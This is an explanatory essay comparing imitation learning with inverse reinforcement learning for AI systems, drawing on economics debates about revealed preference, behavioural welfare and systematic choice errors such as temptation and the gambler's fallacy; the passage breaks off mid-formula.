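# Imitating human behaviour versus inferring human welfare in training AI

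## Choices, preferences and welfare, and two ways to learn from what people do

Developers of AI systems often want a machine to act on what a person wants, which is hard to write down as instructions. So they train on records of behaviour, such as the routes drivers took, the products shoppers bought and the answers human raters picked. These records contain mistakes, because people forget things, misread their options and take whatever is in front of them. Many of these mistakes follow regular patterns, so collecting more records does not average them out. A developer can train a system to copy what people do, including their mistakes, or try to infer from the behaviour what would be good for those people and build a system that acts on that. The second approach requires a way to tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Economists have argued about versions of this problem since 1938, when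 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases, a method called revealed preference.

### Choice, preference and welfare

A choice is the option a person takes from those available, and an onlooker can record it. A preference is a ranking in the person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and the encyclopedia's entry *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonist theories (pleasure), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (things that are good for people whether or not they want them).

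A person's choices, preferences and welfare do not always match. Someone who prefers tea but presses the coffee button has made a choice that does not match their preference. Someone who wants a cigarette and lights one has chosen what they prefer, but the cigarette may not serve their welfare.

Standard economics joins choice to welfare with three premises, which the economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) spells out roughly as follows:

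1. Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. Preferences guide choices: when people choose, they seek to benefit themselves.

The premises let an economist judge whether someone is better off by asking what that person would choose. Bernheim imagines a policy that will leave a woman called Norma eating a salad instead of a sandwich. Without the premises, whether she is better off seems to be a matter of opinion. Given the premises, the economist only has to ask whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich, which is a question of fact. Bernheim grants that this concept of welfare may fall short of a philosopher's ideal, but finds it tolerable as long as it captures important aspects of well-being and economists can apply it.

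A second Norma story shows how the swap can go wrong. She must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she misremembers and thinks the yellow box holds bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. An observer who applied the premises mechanically would conclude that Norma prefers pears to apples. Bernheim's diagnosis is that her *direct* judgment, about the fruit she actually cares about, is fine, while her *indirect* judgment, about the boxes as a means to fruit, rests on a false belief. On Bernheim's account, behavioural economists have cast doubt on various indirect judgments and on no direct ones. That rescues a qualified form of the first premise. (Bernheim gives up the second, because people may have no settled preferences for their choices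 to express.)

### The gap between the actual and the considered choice

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, offer a compact notation for such cases. Let X stand for the person's tastes and circumstances. D(X) is the choice the person actually makes. D\*(X) is the choice the same person would make with all the information feasibly accessible at the time, a full understanding of the situation and careful thought. The error is the difference:

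ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

Suppose a worker puts 3% of salary into a pension (D) but would, on full consideration, put in 8% (D\*). Then ε is minus five percentage points. A sensible investment that later loses money still has an ε of zero, because D\* does not depend on hindsight. D\* also differs between people, and another worker's might be 2%. Records contain D but not D\*, which is a hypothetical choice, so anyone who wants D\* or ε has to assume something about one of them.

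Ludwig and colleagues use the notation to show that familiar policies depend on strong assumptions. An economist who uses revealed preference to argue that people should be left alone assumes that ε is zero, or too small to justify intervening. On this view, the worker who saves 3% wants to save 3%.

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan by default and letting them opt out. A policymaker who nudges assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, so that all workers save too little. A weaker assumption is that the average error is large and in a known direction, in which case the policymaker accepts that some people will end up worse off. Ludwig and colleagues mention workers on the verge of eviction, who may need to save less.

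Traditional recommender systems suggest films or products to each user based on what similar users chose. Their designers assume that ε averages zero after accounting for the features of the person and the choice. If so, predicting D is as good as knowing D\*.

The recommender assumption treats all error as noise, meaning error that varies at random and cancels out over many choices. Systematic mistakes lean the same way across occasions or people, so they don't cancel out. If ten thousand workers each miss their ideal contribution by a random amount, the average contribution is still about right. But if most of them leave the form at a default of 3%, the average is wrong, and adding another ten thousand records makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

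Ludwig and colleagues consider it obvious that people differ in what is best for them and that people make errors that do not average out. They object that none of the three approaches allows for both. An AI system that learns from behaviour inherits this problem, in a form that depends on how it learns.

### Copying the action or inferring the reward

Imitation learning means training a system to act as people acted in recorded examples. An early case was ALVINN, a self-driving system of the late 1980s that learned to mimic human drivers. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the objective as choosing the decision rule π that maximises the average of

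log π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. In words, training raises the probability of whatever the person did. If people facing the same situation took action a in three records out of four, the best rule takes it with probability 0.75, because 0.75 log p + 0.25 log(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.75. The system ends up reproducing the proportions in its data. As Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, none of this requires any assumption that the recorded actions were optimal. The developer never has to take a view on ε, and the system reproduces it along with everything else.

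Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies this function and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but works badly for cleaning a table, because nobody knows quite what numbers to write. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead set out to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical procedure guesses the reward, computes how a person with that reward would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the guess until the two match. The developer can then have a system maximise the inferred reward, including in situations the record does not cover.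 The largest real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

The middle step, computing how a person with a given reward would behave, calls for a choice model: an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and errors together produce behaviour. Strict optimality is a poor one, because a single odd detour would contradict it. The usual replacement is logit choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

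P(a) ∝ exp(R(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of action a, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Better options are more likely, and worse ones still happen. With two options the ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of the difference in reward, so an observer can run the formula backwards: take the logarithm of how many times more often the person picks one than the other, and the result is the reward difference. (Only differences come out this way, since adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. For decisions that unfold over time, R(a) gives way to a value that counts an action's later consequences as well.)

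This formula has two different interpretations. Some machine learning work treats the randomness as error, so a person who takes the less rewarding option has made a mistake. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person makes no error and is responding to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. A driver who takes the slow road one day in ten may have missed the turning, or may have wanted to look at the sea. Under both interpretations, people choose the option with the higher average reward more often. Logit choice can therefore account for random noise, but a systematic mistake that leads people to choose the worse option more often will look like a preference.

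Language models go through both kinds of training. Sun and van der Schaar classify pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as imitation. In both, a model learns to predict the next word, in existing text during pretraining and in example answers during fine-tuning. They classify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a form of IRL. In RLHF, developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of answers and train the model to score well on it.

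Both methods can also use the same data. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, first trained a small language model to copy 4,000 example answers. This copy beat the original model in 79.0% of head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties. They then inferred a reward from the same answers, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and trained the copy further on that reward, which raised its win rate to 85.8%. Training on the reward without the copying stage gave a win rate of only 72.1%. So inference can extract something from demonstrations that copying misses. But the experiment has little bearing on human mistakes, because another AI model wrote the example answers and a third judged the results. The reward also measured how much an answer resembled a demonstration rather than the model's own earlier output, so any bad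 habit of the demonstrator's that showed up in the eight features would have scored well.

### The snack and the fruit

The difficulty shows in a hypothetical case where a person chooses between a snack and a piece of fruit every afternoon. When choosing on the spot, they take the snack 75% of the time. When ordering a week ahead, from the same two options and for the same hour, they pick the fruit 80% of the time. An AI kitchen assistant trained on these records then has to decide which to serve.

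| Records used in training | A copying assistant serves the snack | Inferred reward, snack minus fruit (logit) | An assistant that maximises this reward serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot choices | 75% of the time | ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ +1.10 | the snack, always |
| Week-ahead orders | 20% of the time | ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.39 | the fruit, always |
| Both, in equal numbers | 47.5% of the time | ln(0.475/0.525) ≈ −0.10 | the fruit, always |

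Inference does not settle the matter here, because it amplifies whichever tendency is stronger in the data. An assistant that imitates on-the-spot choices serves the snack on three days in four, while one that infers a preference from them serves it every day. If the snack was a mistake, the second assistant makes that mistake more often than the person did. The mixed records slightly favour fruit, but they would favour the snack if on-the-spot choices made up more than about 55% of the data. That share depends on how the developer collected the records, not on the person's welfare.

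Using the notation above, we count the snack as 1 and the fruit as 0. The records fit equally well whether the considered choice is fruit every day or the snack every day. If it is fruit, the on-the-spot error averages +0.75 and the week-ahead error averages +0.20. If it is the snack, the averages are −0.25 and −0.80.

Real people do behave like this. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, who chose once a week ahead and again on the day. Among the 50 who had just had lunch both times, 74% chose fruit a week ahead, but about 70% took a chocolate bar or a salty snack on the day. In Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), 389 grocery shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles ordered food for home delivery and could swap items at the door. When they were not bound to their orders, 46% swapped at least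 one item, and the final baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories.

A numerical example from Read and van Leeuwen seems to support the view that the week-ahead order shows what the person really wants. Suppose the healthy option yields 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while the unhealthy one yields 100 at once and 100 later, and suppose people count any benefit that is not immediate at half its value. On the spot, the unhealthy option wins by 150 to 125. A period in advance, all the benefits are in the future and count half, so the healthy option wins by 112.5 to 100. The benefits are the same in both cases, so the extra weight on the present seems to explain the switch.

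Advance orders have problems too. Ordering an apple for next week requires no sacrifice today, and Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people will demand self-control from their future selves that they will not exercise now. Hunger at the time of ordering also affected choices when it should not have. Among employees who would receive their snack just after lunch, 74% ordered fruit if they had just eaten, but only 56% did if they were hungry. Economists have still mostly favoured the advance choice, a practice that Sadoff and colleagues describe as "simply tradition".

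If someone ordered fruit last week but would now, at four in the afternoon, choose the snack, what should the assistant serve?

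## The view that choices should be taken as they stand

According to a long-standing view from economics, the assistant should serve the snack because the person would pick it at four o'clock from what is on offer. If the person had wanted to rule the snack out, they could have told the assistant last week not to bring one. In machine learning, imitation is close to this view.

### Welfare defined by choice

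Before 1938, economists explained demand by supposing that consumers maximise utility, a quantity nobody could measure. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson tried to explain demand without utility. He assumed that someone who buys bundle x when they could have afforded y never buys y when they can afford x, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

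Suppose apples and pears cost $2 each, and a shopper spends $12 on four apples and two pears. Two apples and four pears would have cost the same. The next day apples cost $1 and pears $3, and the shopper spends $14 on two apples and four pears, although the previous day's bundle would now cost only $10. No fixed ranking that puts one bundle above the other fits both days. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record of purchases contains no conflicts of this kind, including indirect ones involving several bundles, an economist can write down a utility function that fits it. Such a function summarises the purchases and implies nothing about what the shopper thinks or feels.

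A person can be consistently wrong, though, so consistency isn't the same as welfare. The best-known modern argument for linking the two is in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), which the economists Gul and Pesendorfer wrote against neuroeconomics, a programme to bring brain scans and psychological evidence into economic theory. In a set of lecture slides, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, they call the economist's notion of welfare "a definition, not a theory", by which being better off means having what one would choose. They argue that evidence about the brain cannot disprove a definition, so a critic can only propose a different one, and they think neuroeconomists have none to offer.

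The definition suits economists' data. Gul and Pesendorfer, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), write that such data show, at best, what someone wants or has chosen in a particular situation. A doctor cannot measure a patient's aversion to risk by examining them.

A definition can still be a bad one if people's choices plainly go wrong by their own standards. Much of the defence therefore argues that an apparent mistake may reflect something the analyst has not seen. The worker who leaves a pension contribution at 3% may be paying off a credit card at 20% interest, or may expect to leave the job within months. The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer discusses a harder case in *The case for mindful economics*, a reply to the essay. American tourists in London often look left before stepping off the kerb, and cars hit some of them. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that the strategy of crossing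 only when no car is coming may be unavailable to the tourist because of a constraint in the tourist's own mind.

Their 2001 model of temptation explains the snack and the fruit in a similar way. In the model, the value someone gets from an option depends on what else was available. Suppose the fruit is worth 10 to the person and the snack 6, and the effort of turning down a snack on the table takes away 5. With only fruit on the table, the person gets 10. With both there, taking the snack yields 6 and taking the fruit yields 10 − 5 = 5. So the person takes the snack at four o'clock, but a week ahead would rather have only fruit brought. The person has had the same tastes all along and has made no mistake, even though an observer sees a reversal.

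### The case against correcting people

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives three reasons why choices might guide judgments of welfare: they may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may matter in itself. Evidence that people choose badly counts directly against only the first reason. Someone who distrusts officials, or who thinks adults are entitled to run their own lives, can accept all of that evidence and still defer to people's choices.

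The argument about government depends on who would correct people's choices, and by what standard. To call the snack a mistake, an analyst has to decide that the judgment made a week ahead outranks the one made while hungry, or that health outranks pleasure, and the records contain neither ranking. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) argue that every proposed method for inferring welfare from inconsistent choices relies on values that welfare economists hold. Thoma (2020) sees a liberal merit in the orthodox method, because economists who infer preferences from choices show humility about other people's interests.

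Even a cautious theory of error leaves a lot of judgement to whoever applies it. Another paper titled *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, this one on regulation, proposes that regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided the choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. Regulators may set the presumption aside on grounds of welfare, which can involve philosophical questions about what a good life is. Someone also has to decide which choices are informed and unbiased enough. A company that builds such decisions into an assistant makes them for all its users.

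Gul and Pesendorfer feared a state that would act as a kindly therapist, sometimes hiding facts from people and making decisions for them. Camerer says this misrepresents what neuroeconomists want. He adds that evidence that people make mistakes can even be a reason for less regulation, where the market already supplies advice or restraint.

The anti-paternalist argument has a weak point, which is that deference is a value too. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev list consumer sovereignty among the axioms behind standard welfare economics, next to the assumption that choices do not depend on context. Once context does matter, someone has to pick the context. The developer of the kitchen assistant does so by training it on either the on-the-spot choices or the week-ahead orders. Still, deciding which records to copy takes less theory than deciding which choices were wrong, and the developer can leave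 that decision to the user. (Robert Sugden, who with Infante and Lecouteux (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticised the practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes, opposes paternalism on different grounds.)

### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to write down how to weigh a safe following distance against speed or a preference for the middle lane. Their method, presented in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), lets a machine do as well as a human demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standard, without anyone learning what that standard is.

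They describe each situation s by a list of features φ(s), each scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. The value of a policy π (a rule for acting) is the total reward it can expect to collect, where each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ. Because the reward is linear, the weights come out of the sum:

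value(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The quantity μ(π) is how much of each feature the policy collects on average, and the weights play no part in it. Two policies that collect the same features therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Near misses cost little. If the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, and the machine's feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, then

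|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the developer can count features in the demonstrations, find a policy with nearly the same counts, and stop there.

The choice between the snack and the fruit is a simple example. Let the two features be treat and health, so that a snack scores (1, 0) and a piece of fruit scores (0, 1). Each afternoon is a separate decision, so we don't need discounting. The person takes the snack 75% of the time, which gives average features of (0.75, 0.25). Suppose the true reward is either A, with weights (0.8, 0.2), or B, with weights (0.2, 0.8).

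| What happens each afternoon | Average features | Earned if A is true | Earned if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| An assistant copies, slightly off | (0.74, 0.26) | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| An assistant always serves the snack | (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| An assistant always serves the fruit | (0, 1) | 0.200 | 0.800 |

Under either reward, the copying assistant earns within 0.006 of what the person earns. An assistant that always serves fruit earns 0.45 more than the person if B is the true reward and 0.45 less if A is. Getting that gain without risking the loss requires knowing whether the person chooses the snack out of taste or by mistake. The person earns less than the maximum under both rewards. This is consistent with the argument, because Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert tries to maximise the reward, not that the expert succeeds.

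Their algorithm finds a matching policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Look for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise train a new policy that does as well as possible under those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the developer can mix the collected policies in the proportions that bring the average features closest to the expert's. In the snack case, the developer would mix "always snack" and "always fruit" three to one.

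The method estimates a reward in step 2, so it is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Its guarantee holds even if that estimate is wrong, which matters because many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour. *Model-free imitation learning with policy optimization* classes the method as an imitation algorithm. The paper's own method learns the policy directly from the expert's behaviour, without settling on a reward.

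The number of demonstrations needed is modest. For k features, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

In the snack case, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the worst-case figure is about 1,750 afternoons. On a simulated 128-by-128 grid, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than a program that repeated the expert's action in squares it had seen and moved at random elsewhere. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

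They also tried the method on a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided every collision, and the learned policy's collision score was 0.0001. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible and scored 0.117, while the learned policy scored 0.133. The method cannot distinguish a driver who means to crash from one who crashes by accident.

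Copying people's choices requires no theory of error, and it keeps the system's behaviour close to what people already do, which makes it easier to predict. But it also ties the system's performance to the demonstrator's, although a copy can do better than its demonstrators when their errors average out, and worse when its own small errors build up. The developer's values also enter through the choice of features. An assistant whose only feature was "treat" could satisfy the guarantee and still be careless about the person's health, even if the person cared about it.

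Rawat and Rust compare imitation learning to the branch of econometrics that summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Such models cannot measure how a change in policy affects welfare, and they are poor at predicting the effects of changes that have no close precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its past sales show little about what a lower tax would do. Economists who inferred car buyers' preferences could simulate a lower tax, and found that combining it with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off. Abbeel and Ng's method falls between imitating behaviour and inferring welfare. It can drive in traffic the expert never met, because it matches features instead of particular actions, but it can't be used to judge whether the expert's driving was good.

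### Objections from Sen, Hausman and Camerer

Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) attacks the use of one ranking both to predict what a person does and to represent their welfare. Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's pain upsets them acts from sympathy, and feels better for it. Someone who acts from commitment does what they think is right even though they expect another choice would leave them better off. In Sen's illustration, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The annoyance suggests that the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners but would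 have enjoyed the large one more.

Bernheim gives the example of someone who splits a sum of money equally with a partner, purely to avoid guilt. That person might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split in their favour, but no experiment with choices can reveal this, because anyone who chooses the unequal split is responsible for it. In a formal version, the person always picks the most virtuous option, so the choices are consistent, but well-being depends on a different quantity that never affects those choices. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) combined choices with people's reports of how they felt, and concluded that standard revealed-preference methods mismeasure welfare in well-known experiments on sharing.

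A defender can reply that an assistant should still give the polite boy the small apple if he picks it. Giving him the large one because he would enjoy it more would override his manners, and people generally want their helpers to respect their principles. This seems right about what the assistant should do, but it gives up the claim that choices measure how well someone's life goes, which was the point in dispute.

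The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that preferences lead to action only in combination with beliefs. Norma, for example, took the pears believing they were bananas. Hausman also says, in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, that economists treat preferences both as motivating people's choices and as indicating what is good for them. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise defend the idea that preferences and beliefs are states of mind as real as the electrons that physicists infer.

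The natural reply is to tell Norma what is in the box and let her choose again. This respects her judgment and introduces few of the analyst's own values, but it implies that her first choice lacked authority. It is also little help to a developer who has old records and cannot go back to inform the people in them, so a system that copies those records will keep handing out pears.

Camerer disputes the idea that hidden constraints can explain mistakes away. Tourists who look left before crossing a London street are physically able to look right. Camerer thinks their mistake is better described as a failure at a Stroop task, in which a slower, deliberate response has to override a well-practised but wrong one. In the original task, people see the name of one colour printed in ink of another and have to name the ink colour. People improve at such tasks with practice and get worse when tired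 or distracted, so Camerer expects tourists on the phone to step out in front of cars more often. In a related experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, people holding a seven-digit number in mind resisted a tempting snack less well than people holding a two-digit one.

Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that distraction tightens the constraint. But to call safe crossing "unavailable" to the tourist, they must already know that the tourist wants to avoid the cars, and they did not learn that from the step into the road. The constraint also gives a passer-by no reason not to pull the tourist back. Hidden effort is a more plausible explanation for the snack, where the person may really prefer giving in over making the effort to resist. Whether a given choice is more like the tourist's or the snacker's is a question of fact, and calling both choices preferences does not answer it.

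Camerer also gives a counterexample to the claim that only choices can reveal a person's attitude to risk. Hsu and colleagues studied ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, and found that it varied with activity in one region of the brain. By extrapolating to zero activity, they predicted a value of 0.85 on their scale for patients with damage to that region. The patients' choices gave 0.82. This result concerns prediction more than welfare, since a scan that predicts a choice does not show whether the choice is a good one. Others doubt that economists ever relied only on choice data. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard theory has content that no choice procedure could reveal. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, call Gul and Pesendorfer's distinction between relevant and irrelevant evidence arbitrary.

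Societies already act on rough theories of when people choose badly. Camerer notes that in most American states people may consent to sex at around 16, vote at 18 and drink at 21, and he doubts that any coherent account of adolescence explains those ages. He objects that revealed preference solves the problem of telling when choices depart from preferences by assuming that they never do. He accepts that anyone who drops this assumption must supply a theory of when they do, and he would prefer one that identifies a person's mistakes from that person's own choices.

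## The view that the preference behind a mistake can be recovered

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose looking for mistakes in people's own choices. They accept that people often choose badly, but they think people err in regular ways while pursuing their own goals. An observer who knows how someone errs can then infer that person's goals from their choices. Some researchers in inverse reinforcement learning propose a computational version of this idea. They model how a person with given preferences would behave, mistakes included, and use the model to infer preferences from behaviour.

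### A bettor and a coin

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a bet on a fair coin. A bet on heads pays a dollar with probability 0.55 if the coin lands heads, and a bet on tails pays a dollar with probability 0.45 if it lands tails. Heads is the better bet because its overall chance of paying is 27.5%, compared with 22.5% for tails. Suppose a woman who has just seen the coin land heads several times in a row bets on tails. If she thinks tails has probability p, she expects the tails bet to pay with probability 0.45p and the heads bet with probability 0.55(1 − p). Tails looks better to her only if p is above 0.55, so her bet reveals a false belief about the coin.

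This inference assumes that she wants the dollar and does not otherwise care how the coin lands. An economist determined to find no mistake could instead say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, but has no such taste when she has seen no flips. Kőszegi and Rabin call these preferences "wacky" and think it much more likely that she commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

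An observer can also measure the belief exactly. For various numbers r between 0 and 1, the observer offers her a choice between a bet that pays with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails and one that pays with probability r if it lands heads. If p is her probability of tails, she is indifferent when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which happens at r = p, so the value of r at which she switches is her belief. Such a bettor might switch at 0.50 before seeing any flips, at 0.55 after six heads and at 0.45 after six tails.

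Once the observer knows the belief, it helps to reveal other preferences. Suppose that after six heads this bettor would rather have blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads than the other way round. Write B and H for what the two berries are worth to her. The first gamble beats the second by

(0.55B + 0.45H) − (0.45B + 0.55H) = 0.10(B − H)

so she must like blueberries more. Had she known the true odds, both gambles would have been worth the same to her, and her choice would have revealed nothing. An observer who put her bets down to a changing taste for heads and tails would also learn nothing about berries.

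The general method has three steps:

1. Find a setting where it is obvious what people want, such as a small bet for money, so that their choices reveal what they believe.
2. Compare those beliefs with the facts.
3. If the two differ, write a theory of preferences and mistakes that explains the behaviour in this and as many other settings as possible, and use it where preferences are less obvious.

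The theory in step 3 will often include a claim about when people do *not* make mistakes, because their choices on those occasions show their preferences most directly.

The method can support a judgment about welfare that the person herself would reject. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) gives the example of a bettor offered gambles on coin A, which has just landed heads three times. One gamble pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, an average of $105. The other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, an average of $102.50. She takes the second because she thinks tails is due. Coin B is new, and its gambles are slightly worse: $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails. With no run of heads to mislead her, she takes the first, which averages $104.50, so she is $2 better off on average with coin B. But if she could choose between the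 coins, she might well choose A, which offers more money and which she thinks she can predict. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that preferences can be "revealed by behavior, even when they are not implemented by behavior".

Kőszegi and Rabin deny that this imposes the economist's values on her, since they derive her preferences from what she does. They admit to making assumptions that no choice could confirm, but argue that standard economics does too. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. In principle, this person might be happiest if death were the only option and there were no cake to turn down. No choice could refute that, because giving the person a choice means offering the cake. Everyone dismisses the idea on grounds of common sense, and Kőszegi and Rabin want to dismiss a taste for tails after a run of heads on the same grounds. This seems a fair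 reply to economists who claim to rely on choices alone, but it does not show that every assumption about mistakes is as safe as the one about the coin.

The same approach can expose false beliefs about one's own future behaviour. Suppose someone can choose to be paid a small amount for either exercising or watching television tomorrow, and the amount is too small to affect what they do. They always choose to be paid for exercise and then always watch television, so they lose money by mispredicting themselves. If they would also commit to exercise in advance when given the chance, Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that they want to exercise and overrate their self-control. A serious limit of this test is that it works only when the later choice is predictable. Someone who watches television 75% of the time might choose the payment for exercise as an incentive to exercise, and Kőszegi and Rabin could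 not find a way to distinguish that motive from a false belief. The same problem would arise with the person who takes the snack on three afternoons in four.

Coin flips matter little to an economy, but Kőszegi and Rabin think similar errors affect larger decisions. Small investors trade so often that the costs take a substantial part of their returns. Perhaps they enjoy trading. If they also bet that the shares they have just bought will beat the others, a false belief becomes the better explanation. (This test is hypothetical, since the studies of overtrading did not record such bets.)

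Studies of addiction provide more direct evidence. Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Satiated addicts offered significantly less than deprived ones, although both groups were buying for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin take this to show that even experienced addicts do not fully appreciate a craving when they are not feeling it. This kind of error is called projection bias, in which people underestimate how much a change in their state, such as becoming hungry, will change what they want.

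### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) applies a similar argument to machine learning. Its example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. The pantry reliably orders milk and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and has been coping by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The owner eats whatever Doritos are there, so the pantry orders more, and large bags gradually replace the small ones.

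The pantry's maker promised that it would learn the owner's preferences, but it has only learned to predict what the owner will eat. It has also undone the owner's arrangement for keeping the habit in check. More data would make its predictions more accurate without fixing this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the term "inversion problem" for any task where the goal depends on a state of mind that the behavioural data do not measure directly. They think such problems are everywhere, including in social media feeds and in software that learns from radiologists' diagnoses. By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is close to D\*, the considered choice. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

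They compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander cannot see out and knows only how long each pulse of sound takes to return. The commander needs physics to convert that time into a distance, because the speed of sound in water varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres per second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. A commander who assumed a speed 10% too high would overestimate every distance by 10%, and sending more pulses would not correct the error. Data on behaviour also need a theory to interpret them, but this is easier to miss because a click already seems to mean "I like this".

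Search engines provide a successful example. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down, partly because they stop reading early. An engine that ranked results by clicks alone would keep promoting whatever it had already put first. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking people's eyes, and engineers built ranking algorithms that correct for it. Suppose that 80% of searchers look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth, and that 16% of all searchers click on the first and 8% on the fifth. Then 20% of those who looked at the first result clicked on it, compared with 40% for the fifth, which suggests that the fifth is better even though it got half as many clicks.

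The preference is easier to recover in this case than in the pantry case, because eye-tracking measured the source of the error separately from the clicks, and hardly anyone would say that a searcher prefers a result because it is listed first. With Doritos, it is much less clear how strong the temptation is, or how much of it to discount.

In 2023, Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no formal techniques that combined psychology and machine learning to solve inversion problems. Psychologists usually establish the direction of an effect, for example that people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically. To correct the data, an engineer also needs to know how large the effect is. They mention impatience as an effect that researchers have quantified. Psychologists had documented for decades that people's plans change as a reward gets close, and economists then wrote formulas with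 parameters they could estimate.

Even so, they think a partial correction is worthwhile. A pantry that ordered all the fruit and vegetables its owner ate, but treated the Doritos as a possible temptation, would be an improvement. They also suggest learning from small surveys and from behaviour that takes more thought than a click.

### The formula that two fields share

Economists already had much of what was needed to infer preferences from choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to recover people's preferences and beliefs, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which usually takes the objective as given and asks how to achieve it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have to infer the objective from behaviour, as economists do, and they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

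In both fields, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it is expected to lead to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows from taking action a in situation s, and γ is the same discount factor as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The person then follows the logit rule:

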